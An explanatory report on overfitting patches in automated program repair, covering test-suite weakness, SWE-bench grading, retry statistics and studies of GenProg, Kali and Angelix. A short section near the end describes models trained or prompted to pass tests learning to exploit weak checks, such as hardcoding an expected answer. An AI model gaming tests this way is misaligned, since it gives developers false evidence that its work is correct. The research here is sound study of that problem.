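# Overfitting patches in automated program repair: fixes that pass the tests but are wrong

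## What is an overfitting patch?

Automated program repair is the use of software to fix bugs in other software. A repair tool proposes changes to a faulty program's source code, called patches, and keeps one that appears to work. Most tools judge a patch by running the program's test suite, a collection of checks that each give the program some input and compare the result with the one its developers expect. An overfitting patch passes all of these checks but is still wrong. Early repair tools produced mostly overfitting patches, and tools built on language models still produce them.

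### The repair loop

GenProg, an early and much-studied tool for C programs, shows the usual procedure. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, describe how it works:

1. The tool receives the faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. The failing test exposes the bug, and the passing tests describe behaviour that the repair has to preserve.
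2. It looks for the fault by recording which statements run during the failing tests. This step is called fault localization.
3. It makes candidate patches at those places, by deleting code or copying in code from elsewhere in the same program. The bet is that a program which gets some piece of logic wrong in one place probably gets it right in another.
4. It applies each candidate, runs the tests and scores the candidate by the tests it passes. Candidates with better scores are more likely to survive, and the tool recombines and mutates the survivors into the next batch.
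5. It stops when some candidate passes every test, or when time runs out.

Other tools replace the trial and error with constraint solving. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) explains how Nopol does this to repair `if` conditions in Java programs. Nopol runs the tests, derives from those runs a logical constraint that the new condition must satisfy, and gives the constraint to a solver. The resulting patch passes the tests by construction, but the constraint comes only from the tests, so the patch isn't guaranteed to be correct in cases they don't cover.

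A candidate patch is a proposed change that has not yet been tested. If the patched program passes every test in use, the patch is plausible, a term Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) use in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. A correct patch gives the intended behaviour on all inputs, including those the tests do not cover. An overfitting patch is plausible but not correct. Adding a test can make a plausible patch implausible, but it does not change whether the patch is correct.

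The word "overfitting" comes from machine learning. A model overfits when it picks up accidental patterns in its training data, so that it does well on that data but badly on held-out data, which was not used to fit it. Smith and colleagues applied the term to program repair. The tests that guide the repair tool are the training data, and a second test suite, withheld from the tool, is the held-out data. A patch overfits if it passes the first suite but fails part of the second.

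To measure this, the researchers needed programs with two independent test suites, which are rare. They found them in a university programming course, where students had submitted 998 distinct buggy versions of six small C programs. The instructor had written one suite from the text of the assignments. The researchers built the other mainly with KLEE, an automatic test generator, to exercise every branch of a model solution. They could then give a repair tool one suite and judge its patches with the other.

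### A leap-year example

In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year such as 1900 must be divisible by 400. The function below checks for century years but omits the exception for those divisible by 400.

```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024) == True     # passes
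assert is_leap(2023) == False    # passes
assert is_leap(2000) == True     # fails
```

Here are three patches that a repair tool might propose.

```python
# special-cases the tested year
def is_leap(year):
    if year == 2000:
        return True
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0

# deletes the century check
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

# correct
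def is_leap(year):
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return year % 400 == 0
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The table gives each version's answer for the three tested years and for two years that no test covers.

| Version | 2024 (test) | 2023 (test) | 2000 (test) | 1900 (untested) | 2400 (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | True | False | True | False | True |
| Original | True | False | **False** | False | **False** |
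| Special case | True | False | True | False | **False** |
| Deleted check | True | False | True | **True** | True |
| Correct patch | True | False | True | False | True |

(Wrong answers in bold.)

All three patches pass all three tests, so a tool can't use the test results to choose between them. If the search reaches the deletion first, the tool accepts it. This happens in practice. Qi and colleagues found that most of the patches three early tools accepted were wrong and amounted to deleting functionality.

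### Incomplete fixes and regressions

The two wrong patches fail differently. Yu and colleagues define the difference by dividing the program's possible inputs into those on which the original program misbehaves, here called *B*, and those on which it behaves correctly, here called *C*. A patch corrects the program's behavior on some part *R* of *B* and breaks it on some part *X* of *C*. For a correct patch, *R* is all of *B* and *X* is empty.

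If *R* is only part of *B*, the patch is an incomplete fix. In the example, *B* is the set of years divisible by 400, and the special-case patch repairs exactly one of them. If *X* is not empty, the patch has introduced a regression, meaning it broke something that used to work. The deletion repairs every year in *B*, so it completely fixes the reported bug, but it breaks 1900, 2100 and every other century year not divisible by 400.

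An incomplete fix with no regression breaks nothing that worked before, but a regression can make the program worse overall. The original function is wrong for one year in every 400, and the version with the deleted check is wrong for three, even though it passes every test and the original failed one.

A patch can also do both. Suppose the tool changes the century rule to `return year >= 2000`. The years 2000, 2400 and 2800 now come out right, but 1600 is still wrong (an incomplete fix) and 2100 has become wrong (a regression). Yu and colleagues studied 26 overfitting patches that Nopol produced for bugs in Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java bugs. They found that 13 were incomplete fixes and 19 introduced regressions, including 6 that did both. They judged the patches against the human developers' fixes, which researchers call reference patches.

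### From failing tests to written issues

GenProg and Nopol need a failing test to start from. Developers often have only a user's written report of a problem, called an issue, and no test that shows it yet. Many current tools start from an issue. These tools are agents, systems in which a language model reads the code, runs commands and edits files over many steps. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) describes the field's move from search and constraint solving to agents that can handle the whole process, from understanding the issue to validating the patch.

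This work still uses the stages of the old loop, though in a looser order. Agentless, an earlier tool based on a language model, goes through localization, repair and validation as three separate phases. Later agents let the model direct more of the process, according to *From Finding to Fixing* (2026), which studies how much fault localization helps them.

SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark for such tools. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, assembled 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a pull request, a proposed change that the project's developers had accepted, which resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. The researchers separated the fix from the tests, then ran the tests once without the fix and once with it. This gave them two groups of tests to grade with:

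- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail before the developers' fix and pass after it. They check that a patch deals with the issue.
- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after. They check that a patch has not broken something else.

The repair tool receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but neither group of tests. To grade its patch, the benchmark software restores the old code, adds the tests from the pull request, applies the patch and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and a test missing from the results counts as failed. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a patch that fixes half the bug therefore gets the same mark as one that breaks another feature, or as no patch at all.

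The two groups of tests check for the two ways a patch can be wrong. Jimenez and colleagues report that 40% of the tasks have at least two FAIL_TO_PASS tests. The other 60% must then have exactly one, so a single test has to detect an incomplete fix. A median of 51 further tests check for regressions, but these come from the test files that the pull request edited, which may not be the project's whole suite.

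*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of a screened version of the benchmark, says that passing the FAIL_TO_PASS tests "means the edit solves the issue". In this report's terms, a patch that passes both groups of tests is only plausible, because it may still be wrong. The screening did little to address this. Software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. The reviewers had to rate whether the issue was clear and whether the tests might reject valid solutions, but they could report tests that were weak enough to accept a wrong patch only in a free-form field for other major problems.

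The machine-learning analogy is also looser here than it was for GenProg. An agent that has never seen the grading tests cannot have tuned its patch to them, but the patch can still pass them and be wrong. Researchers call that patch overfitting too, and the sense that matters in practice is that a patch passes the tests but does not do what the developers intended.

### Measuring correctness

A patch is correct if it produces the intended behaviour on all inputs. Researchers can't check this directly, because even `is_leap` accepts more integers than anyone could try. Developers also rarely write down the intended behaviour in full; if they did, the repair tool could use it. Researchers therefore rely on three substitutes for this definition, often in combination.

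Held-out tests are the easiest check to repeat. If a patch fails a sound one, that test is a concrete counterexample that anyone can rerun. A pass is much weaker evidence. The patch with `year >= 2000` would pass tests for 1900 and 2400, the two untested years in the table, as well as the three original tests.

Held-out tests can also reject reasonable fixes. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give an example from Django, a Python web framework. The task is to stop a date-selection widget from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The test passes only if the widget returns exactly the string "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions, so a reasonable fix that returns the submitted values fails. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently.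 The audit found material faults in the tests or the problem description of 59.4% of them. Aggarwal and Hu point out that one wrong patch that passes is enough to prove a test suite too weak, but a patch that fails proves nothing until someone works out whether the patch or the test is at fault.

Comparing a patch with the reference patch draws on more of what the developers knew, and the comparison can be automated. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, generated about 4.5 million tests from the behaviour of human-fixed programs and ran them on 638 patches by 14 repair tools, counting any difference in behaviour as a sign of overfitting. The tests caught 274 of the 381 patches that people had labelled overfitting, or 72%. They also raised 6 false alarms among the 257 patches labelled correct, 3 of them because of optimizations or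 imperfections in the human patch. A difference is therefore fairly trustworthy evidence of overfitting, but finding none is much weaker evidence that a patch is correct.

The remaining option is human judgement, which supplied the labels in the first place. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) follows the common practice. Two of its authors read every plausible patch and called it correct if it was semantically equivalent to the developers' fix. A human reader can recognise a correct patch even when it looks nothing like that fix. But readers often lack expertise in the code, and Ye and colleagues object that they frequently built the tool being evaluated.

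Researchers can disagree about whether a patch is overfitting. Three repair tools produced the same patch for Chart-3, a bug in Defects4J. One tool's authors labelled it correct, another's labelled it overfitting, and the third's could not tell. A panel of independent annotators later labelled it overfitting. Ye and colleagues then took the question back to the second and third groups, who agreed after discussion that the patch was correct.

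An overfitting rate is the share of plausible patches found to be wrong, so its accuracy depends on the stand-in for correctness used to judge them. It also depends on whether a study counts patches or bugs. The 2025 evaluation of language models counts bugs, and reports precision as the share of bugs with a plausible patch that also have a correct one. If a tool generates twenty plausible patches for a bug and only one is correct, that bug counts as a full success, although 95% of the patches are wrong.

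## Why can a wrong patch pass every test?

A wrong patch passes every test when it gives wrong results only for inputs that no test uses. Practical test suites almost always leave some inputs untested, so overfitting patches are nearly always possible. How often a repair tool accepts one depends on how many wrong patches pass compared with correct ones, and on how long the tool searches.

### Tests as a partial specification

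*Automatic Programming* (2024) calls any test suite made of inputs and expected outputs an incomplete specification, because it gives the right behaviour only for the inputs it includes. The leap-year function, for example, returns True or False for each year, so there are 2^3000 possible functions for the years 1 to 3000. The three tests determine three of those values, which leaves 2^2997 functions that pass, and only one of them is right. Each test of a new year halves the number that pass, so 1,000 tests would still leave 2^2000.

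A repair tool never produces most of these functions because it makes small edits to existing code, but small edits often pass the tests too. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs. On average, 36.8% of the altered versions still passed the program's tests, and the lowest percentage for any program was 21.2%. The percentage had only a limited relation to how much of the code the tests covered.

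Many of these edits do no harm. A quicksort that sorts the right half of a list before the left half is a different program, but it still sorts the list correctly. Other edits change behaviour that the tests don't check. In a second experiment, the researchers planted bugs in 11 programs, generated thousands of altered versions that passed the tests in use, and then ran a withheld test for each planted bug. For 8 of the 11 programs, at least one altered version passed the withheld test, although the edits were not aimed at the bug. The tests in use had not revealed any difference between that version and the buggy one. This difference was an improvement, but an overfitting patch can differ from a correct one in the same undetected way. The 36.8% is not an estimate for repair, where a patch must also make a failing test pass.

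Other kinds of check also have gaps. The survey *Program Repair* (2022) notes that static analysers, which inspect code without running it, can establish general properties of a program but not that it works as intended. Even a constraint that covers every input can be too loose. For example, a sorting function that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule that its output must be in ascending order. Some early repair experiments checked only a program's exit code, the number it returns to the operating system when it finishes.

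### How many wrong patches pass

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, counted the correct and plausible patches available to two repair tools for C programs, SPR and Prophet. Both tools try a fixed repertoire of edits at the statements most likely to contain the fault. One common edit adds a condition to an existing `if`, comparing a variable with a value that it had during a failing test. For the leap-year function, such an edit could produce this:

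```python
if year % 100 == 0 and year != 2000:
    return False
```

This is another form of the earlier special-case patch. It passes because 2000 appears in the failing test but not in the passing ones. In a larger program, many variables may have a value in the failing run that they never have in the passing runs, and each can be used to write another condition that passes every test.

Patches that delete code often pass the tests because the failing test runs the faulty code but few of the passing tests do. A tool can therefore remove all of that code without making any passing test fail.

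Long and Rinard studied 69 bugs from eight open-source programs, using 16 versions of the search space, some with more places to edit and some with more kinds of edit. For 45 of the bugs, no version contained a correct patch, so any patch that either tool accepts for them is wrong, however well the tool searches. For 15 of the remaining 24, no version contained more than one correct patch, and the most for any bug was four.

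They then ran the tools on those 24 bugs for up to 12 hours each, recorded every plausible patch instead of stopping at the first, and checked which were correct. All the correct patches matched the developers' fixes. The table gives the results for Prophet with its standard search space.

| Programs | Bugs | Plausible patches | Correct patches | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| php | 13 | 285 | 18 | 6.3% |
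| The other programs | 11 | 2,564 | 7 | 0.3% |

The php interpreter has 8,471 tests, and the next largest suite has 773. Long and Rinard attribute the gap between the two rows to php's larger test suite. That explanation is reasonable, but with only one such program, we can't separate the effect of its tests from everything else that is unusual about it. The php tests excluded every wrong patch for three bugs, but for several others, wrong patches still outnumbered correct ones by a factor of ten to a hundred.

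These shares differ from Prophet's success rate because Prophet normally stops at the first plausible patch, and it tries candidates in an order learned from past human fixes. In this experiment it found plausible patches for 22 bugs, and the first one was correct for 15 of them. A good ordering can therefore place a correct patch ahead of many wrong ones by using information that the tests do not contain. But the 22 bugs do not include the 45 for which there was no correct patch to find.

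A larger search space can lead a repair tool to fix fewer bugs correctly, even when it contains correct patches for more of them. Prophet's standard search space had correct patches for 19 bugs and its largest had them for all 24, but the number of bugs for which the first plausible patch was correct fell from 15 to 6. In the largest space, a wrong patch passed first for 11 bugs, and Prophet ran out of time on the other 7. Richer conditions were one cause. When Long and Rinard let the tools use "less than" and "greater than" and compare variables with each other, Prophet's plausible patches outside php rose from 2,564 to 10,968, while the correct ones fell from 7 to 6.

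Some repair tools produce only a few plausible patches per bug, rather than hundreds. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Petke and colleagues ran ten tools on the Java bugs in Defects4J under equal conditions. After three hours, the median was 2 distinct patches per tool and bug, and the mean was 6.71. A developer could read that many, but they could all be wrong, so the share of correct patches matters more than the number of patches.

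### The share of accepted patches that are correct

Suppose that a fraction *p* of a tool's candidate patches are correct, and that a wrong candidate passes the tests with probability *b*. Assume for now that every correct patch passes. Then a fraction *p* of all candidates are correct and pass, and a fraction (1 − *p*)*b* are wrong and pass. The share of accepted patches that are correct is

```text
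p / (p + (1 - p)b)
```

and the overfitting rate is the rest.

With *p* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, a batch of 1,000 candidates contains 300 correct patches and 700 wrong ones, of which 70 pass. The tool accepts 370 patches, and about 81% of them are correct. With *p* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.02, the batch contains 10 correct patches, and about 20 of the 990 wrong ones pass, so about 34% of the accepted patches are correct.

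The tests in the second case are five times as strict, but the tool's candidates are thirty times less likely to be correct. To get back to 81%, the tests would have to pass only about one in 420 wrong candidates, instead of one in 50. So we can conclude little about a repair tool from the fact that its tests catch 98% of wrong patches, unless we also know how often its candidates are correct.

Correct patches sometimes fail the tests, as the Django example showed. If half of the correct patches failed in the first case, the tool would accept 150 correct patches and 70 wrong ones, and the correct share of accepted patches would fall from 81% to 68%.

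*b* depends on the tool as well as the tests. Almost any test will catch a patch that crashes the program, but a patch that is wrong only for a rare input will usually pass. As a tool gets better at writing sensible code, *p* and *b* may therefore rise together. Its overfitting rate still falls if the odds that a candidate is correct, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow faster than *b*.

### What retrying does

When a candidate patch fails the tests, a repair tool can try another. Retrying can raise the overfitting rate because some bugs are much harder than others. The easy bugs tend to get a passing patch early, which leaves the hard ones for later attempts, and a patch that passes on a hard bug is more likely to be wrong. If all bugs were equally difficult and all tests equally strict, retrying would not change the rate, because each new candidate would have the same chances as the last.

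Suppose a tool works on 1,000 bugs, with *p* = 0.5 for half of them and *p* = 0 for the other half, which it cannot fix. A wrong candidate passes with probability *b* = 0.05, and the tool stops at the first candidate that passes. The table shows what the tool accepts on average, assuming its tries are independent.

| Maximum tries per bug | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Share wrong |
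|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 38 | 13% |
| 5 | 465 | 136 | 23% |
| 20 | 476 | 345 | 42% |
| No limit | 476 | 524 | 52% |

On the fixable bugs, each try has a 50% chance of producing a correct patch and a 2.5% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. After 20 tries, the tool has a patch for nearly all 500 bugs, and about 95% of those patches are correct. On the unfixable bugs, the chance that 20 wrong candidates all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the tool accepts a wrong patch for the other 64%.

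The tests are no stricter on the twentieth try than on the first. Between the sixth try and the twentieth, the tool gains about 12 correct patches and 208 wrong ones. Someone who saw only the number of bugs with passing patches rise from 601 to 821 might call this an improvement.

How many tries the tool should make depends on how much harm a wrong patch does. In this example, the fifth try is the first that adds more wrong patches than correct ones. If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct patch does good, the tool should stop after four tries. If it does eight times as much harm, even the first try isn't worth making.

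Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in language models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write many solutions to each of a set of short Python exercises, accepted those that passed the exercises' original tests, and then checked the accepted solutions with a much larger set of held-out tests. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. An accepted solution returns them but also converts each to an integer, so 2.5 becomes 2. It passes the original tests because they contain only integers.

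The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of tries. The models solved the easy exercises in the first few tries, and on the hard ones that remained, wrong solutions were more likely to pass. When the researchers weighted the harm of a wrong solution at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they compared.

They also built a mathematical version with two levels of difficulty, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. In this version, 58% of the exercises are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct solution on each try, and the other 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. A wrong solution passes the tests with probability 0.25. With these values, the calculation above shows that about 16% of passing solutions are wrong after one try and 28% with no limit on tries. The rise is smaller than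 in the invented example because Llama sometimes solves the hard exercises too.

Retrying also cannot raise a model's accuracy above the share of its passing solutions that are correct, however many solutions it writes. Stroebl and colleagues found that for many weaker models, this limit was below the accuracy that GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, achieved with a single try.

The experiment is limited as evidence about repair because the tasks were short exercises written from scratch and the models are now old. The effect was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference. But the arithmetic applies wherever a tool retries against tests, wrong patches can pass those tests, and some bugs are much harder than others.

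Tests also vary in strength. Stroebl and colleagues found that exercises with weak tests accounted for much of the weaker models' disadvantage. Suppose a tool can't fix a bug and makes 20 tries. If each wrong patch has a 1% chance of passing the tests, the tool has an 18% chance of accepting one. If each has a 20% chance, that rises to 99%. Retrying therefore leads tools to accept wrong patches mainly for the bugs with the weakest tests.

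All these figures assume that one try does not affect the next. Retrying helps less, and does less harm, when a tool keeps producing the same wrong patch. If a tool revises its patch after reading the test failures, the patch can become more likely to pass without becoming equally more likely to be right. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studies overfitting after this kind of refinement.

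### Is overfitting inevitable?

Better tests lower *b*, and some other kind of check might seem able to bring it to zero. Al-Bataineh (2026), in *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair*, argues that none can. The paper appeared at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference, in the track for new ideas. Its argument runs as follows:

1. A patch is correct if the patched program meets its specification on every input.
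2. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.
3. Correctness is such a property, so no algorithm can decide for every patched program whether it is correct.
4. Every check that a repair tool can use is therefore incomplete, and overfitting is unavoidable in general.

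The first three steps are sound for programs in general, but the conclusion about overfitting does not follow, because an incomplete check can reject some correct patches without accepting any wrong ones. For example, a tool that accepted a patch only when it had a proof of correctness would never accept a wrong one, provided the specification was right, though it would reject some correct patches for which it found no proof. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but a tool can still be right about every patch it accepts.

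Proving a patch correct for every input can be easy. Nobody can run `is_leap` on every integer, but the correct patch uses only the year's remainders after division by 4, 100 and 400, and the last remainder determines the other two. Once someone has read the code and seen this, checking 400 consecutive years proves the patch correct for every year. Al-Bataineh lists similar exceptions, including programs with finitely many possible inputs and code without loops, and says that overfitting can be eliminated in those cases.

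The leap-year function also shows that overfitting doesn't need undecidability. Anyone who has the rule can easily decide whether the function is correct, but the wrong patches pass because the three tests do not contain the rule. Al-Bataineh's own example mixes a limit on proof with missing information about what the developers wanted. His program has a loop that halves even numbers and replaces each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. Nobody has proved that such a loop ends for every positive whole number, and an automatic prover returned "unknown". But the program also returns 0 for negative inputs that it should reject, and one of its tests expects that 0. Rice's theorem does not explain this second problem, because it starts from a property that someone has already stated.

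The argument in the paper's abstract is more modest. Without a full specification, tests are only a partial check, so overfitting is a structural outcome and not an accident. This is true, but it repeats the earlier point about partial specifications and doesn't depend on any theorem about undecidability.

The theorem also does not give a rate of overfitting. It applies equally to php and to the other programs in Long and Rinard's experiment, where the shares of correct patches were 6.3% and 0.3%. Al-Bataineh says that overfitting can be reduced, and he proposes that tools report an overfitting risk, defined as the proportion of possible inputs left unverified. This measures how much remains unchecked, not the chance that the patch is wrong. If the three leap-year tests are the only verification, the correct patch and the one that deletes the century check get the same score.

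### Training and prompting to pass the tests

The calculations so far assume that wrong patches pass by chance, which is less realistic when a model is trained to pass tests. If the reward is for passing, a patch that special-cases the tested year gets the same reward as a correct one, and training can reinforce either. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect check may learn to exploit the check's weaknesses. In the formula, *b* would then rise even though the tests had not changed.

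The same check can also let wrong solutions into training data. Developers often collect a model's solutions, keep those that pass, and train another model on them as examples of correct work. With *p* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.02, about two thirds of those examples would be wrong.

A prompt can have a similar effect without any training. If a model can see the tests and is told to make them pass, it can follow that instruction literally by hardcoding the expected answer for the year 2000. It may do this without intending to cheat, simply because the special case is easier to find than the missing rule.

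## How often were the patches of the earlier repair tools wrong?

Nearly every study that checked patches from repair tools that predate language models found that most were wrong. For GenProg, 95% of the plausible patches were wrong. Later tools had lower rates, a few of them much lower, but researchers measured these rates in different ways.

### GenProg's 55 repaired bugs

In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs, for $8 each. Two similar tools, AE and RSRepair, soon followed. AE produced patches for 54 of the same bugs. RSRepair, which tries random edits instead of evolving them, produced patches for all 24 bugs its developers chose.

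Qi and colleagues downloaded the patches, applied them and compared the output of the patched programs with the correct output. According to the abstract of a 2025 talk on the work, they had planned to introduce a new repair algorithm, but feedback from reviewers turned the project into a study of correctness.

Most of the patches failed tests they had supposedly passed. For 37 of GenProg's 55 bugs, no reported patch gave the right output on all of those tests. The same was true of 14 of RSRepair's 24 bugs and 27 of AE's 54.

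The cause was the software that ran the tests. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, without checking the image. Of the 155 libtiff patches that GenProg's developers reported, 137 gave wrong output on at least one test.

The test script for the php interpreter is itself a php program. GenProg ran it with the patched interpreter, so a patch could break the test script. If the script crashed, GenProg could still record a pass, because it checked only part of the exit code. GenProg's developers had reported patches for 28 php bugs, but only 5 of those bugs had a plausible patch.

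These failures are not overfitting, because the patches never passed the tests. The table shows what remained once Qi and colleagues had removed them.

| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Wrong share of plausible patches | Bugs correctly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 95% | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 91% | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 89% | 3 of 105 |

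The verdicts are unusually well supported. For every plausible patch that they called wrong, Qi and colleagues wrote a new test that the patched program fails, and they found that the developers' fixes were consistent with their judgements. In 36 of the benchmark's 105 cases, however, the developers had deliberately changed what the program does, so there was no bug to fix. Even if we exclude those cases, GenProg correctly fixed at most 2 of the remaining 69.

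### Kali, a tool that only deletes

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting one statement or block of code, or inserting one early return or exit. The same was true of 37 of RSRepair's 44 plausible patches and 22 of AE's 27. The edits often looked more complicated, which may be why nobody had noticed this.

Typically, the test that exposed the bug was the only one that used the faulty feature, so a patch could pass the tests by disabling that feature. One patch left gzip, a compression program, unable to decompress any non-empty file. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for integer overflow, and the patches removed the check. This brought back an old security hole that could let a remote attacker run their own code.

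Some deletions did less harm than others. The web server lighttpd would not start if its configuration file contained an unknown setting, and the patches removed that check. The result is wrong, but some users might prefer a server that starts despite the unknown setting.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes a statement or block, forces an `if` condition to be always true or always false, or inserts an early return. On the leap-year function, Kali could force the century condition to be false, which has the same effect as deleting the check. Kali considers fewer than 1,700 candidate patches per bug, while the older tools appear to consider tens of thousands.

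Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 3. AE had the same totals, and GenProg found plausible patches for 18 bugs and correct ones for 2. A correct patch can be a deletion. For two of the three bugs Kali patched correctly, the developers' own fix also just removes an `if` statement.

The comparison of plausible patches slightly favours Kali, because Kali ran with repaired test software. GenProg had stopped whenever the faulty version reported a pass, and might have found more plausible patches if it had kept searching. Qi and colleagues suggested that developers use Kali's patches as clues rather than as repairs, because a deletion that makes the failing test pass often points to the lines that need changing.

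### Rerunning GenProg with stronger tests

To see whether better tests would lead GenProg to correct patches, Qi and colleagues fixed the test software and added tests that exposed the known wrong patches. They then reran GenProg for every combination of bug and random seed that had given a wrong patch. It produced 13 new patches, for two bugs, and all 13 were wrong. When they added a test for each of those two bugs and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches.

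One of their two explanations is that GenProg had almost no correct patches to find. The later tool SPR can express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg can express only 3 of those patches. In the earlier formula, *p* was zero for most bugs, so stricter tests could only reduce the number of wrong patches GenProg accepted.

The other explanation is that GenProg's search had little to guide it. GenProg scores candidates by the tests they pass, but most of these bugs had only one failing test. The unpatched program already passed all the others, so a partial fix scored no better than the original. Without partial progress to reward, an evolutionary search becomes close to random. RSRepair's developers had reported that their random search found patches faster than GenProg.

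Tools that used information beyond the tests did better. Prophet, guided by past human fixes, correctly fixed 14 of the 105 bugs. ClearView, an older system, observes a program's normal runs, learns conditions that hold in all of them, and patches the running program when an attack violates one. When a hostile team attacked the Firefox browser through ten vulnerabilities, ClearView's patches stopped nine of the attacks. At least four of the nine patches were correct, although ClearView aimed only to keep the program running.

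### Held-out tests on student programs

Smith and colleagues used withheld tests to measure how much the patches overfitted. Their main runs used 778 of the 998 student programs, those that passed at least one of the instructor's tests and failed at least one. They gave GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair) either all of those tests or a random quarter, half or three quarters of them. They ran each tool 62,240 times, using 20 random seeds for each program and share of the tests. GenProg patched 466 of the programs at least once and TrpAutoRepair 444.

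The researchers then ran the withheld tests, which KLEE had generated. The median patch from each tool passed 75% of them, and the mean was 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. These percentages are shares of tests passed, not shares of correct patches. Since the median patch failed some tests, at least half of the patches did, so the overfitting rate was at least 50%.

Patches passed more of the withheld tests when the tool had been given more of the instructor's tests. The trend was statistically significant, but the share of tests given explained little of the variation between patches.

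Programs that already passed most of their tests were at particular risk, because a patch could break much more than it could fix. TrpAutoRepair tended to make such programs worse. The paper concludes the same about GenProg, but its analysis shows that GenProg broke more than it fixed in programs that initially passed fewer than 75% of their tests, and about as much as it fixed in the others.

The origin of the tests made a large difference. When Smith and colleagues swapped the two suites, so that the tools worked from KLEE's tests and the instructor's tests did the grading, the patches were much worse. One student's function for finding the median of three numbers shows how this happens. It returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was the largest. GenProg's patch included these lines:

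```c
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

Only one of KLEE's six tests has a second number smaller than the first. Its inputs are 2, 0 and 1, and the median happens to be the third number. The patch therefore passes all six. On the instructor's seven tests it repairs one answer and spoils two, so the program went from six passes to five:

| Inputs | Right answer | Before the patch | After the patch |
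|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | **nothing** | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | **8** |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | **2** |

KLEE's tests exercise every branch of the model solution, but a wrong program can still pass a test suite that runs all of the code in a correct one.

The students overfitted too, since their final programs failed some of KLEE's tests. They could submit as often as they liked, and after each submission they learned how many of the instructor's tests had passed, but not what the tests were. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in quality between the students' fixes and the tools' patches. The students were beginners, so this is weak evidence about professional developers.

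Smith and colleagues also tested two remedies. The first was GenProg's usual step of removing unnecessary edits from its patches, which was meant to make them less likely to special-case the tests. Turning this step off made no difference. The second was to combine at least three patches for the same bug into one program that returned the most common answer. This barely helped, because the patches tended to be wrong in the same places. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues later studied the same questions for language models.

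### Constraint-based tools

*Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* (Le, Thung and colleagues, 2018) tested whether tools that derive their patches from constraints are less likely to overfit than tools that edit at random. It studied SemFix and its successor Angelix, which, like Nopol, derive a constraint from the tests and construct an expression that satisfies it. The researchers ran Angelix with its own method of constructing expressions and with two general-purpose alternatives, CVC4 and Enumerative.

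They used a subset of the same student programs and a set of short programming contest solutions, which also had two separate test suites. A patch counted as overfitting if it failed any held-out test.

| Tool | Student programs | Contest programs |
|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 61 of 81 (75%) | 44 of 81 (54%) |
| Angelix with CVC4 | 57 of 71 (80%) | 76 of 91 (84%) |
| Angelix with Enumerative | 48 of 59 (81%) | 80 of 92 (87%) |
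| SemFix | 86 of 99 (87%) | 38 of 56 (68%) |

The combined rates are 81% for the student programs and 74% for the contest programs. Ye and colleagues summarize the study's results as 73% to 81%, but the rates for individual tools varied more widely.

Le and colleagues suggest that Angelix did better because it stays close to the original code. Suppose an expression must equal 1 when *x* is 1 and *y* is 2, which both *x* and *y* − *x* satisfy. If the faulty expression was *x* − *y*, Angelix picks *y* − *x* because it is the smaller change. CVC4 and Enumerative ignore the original expression.

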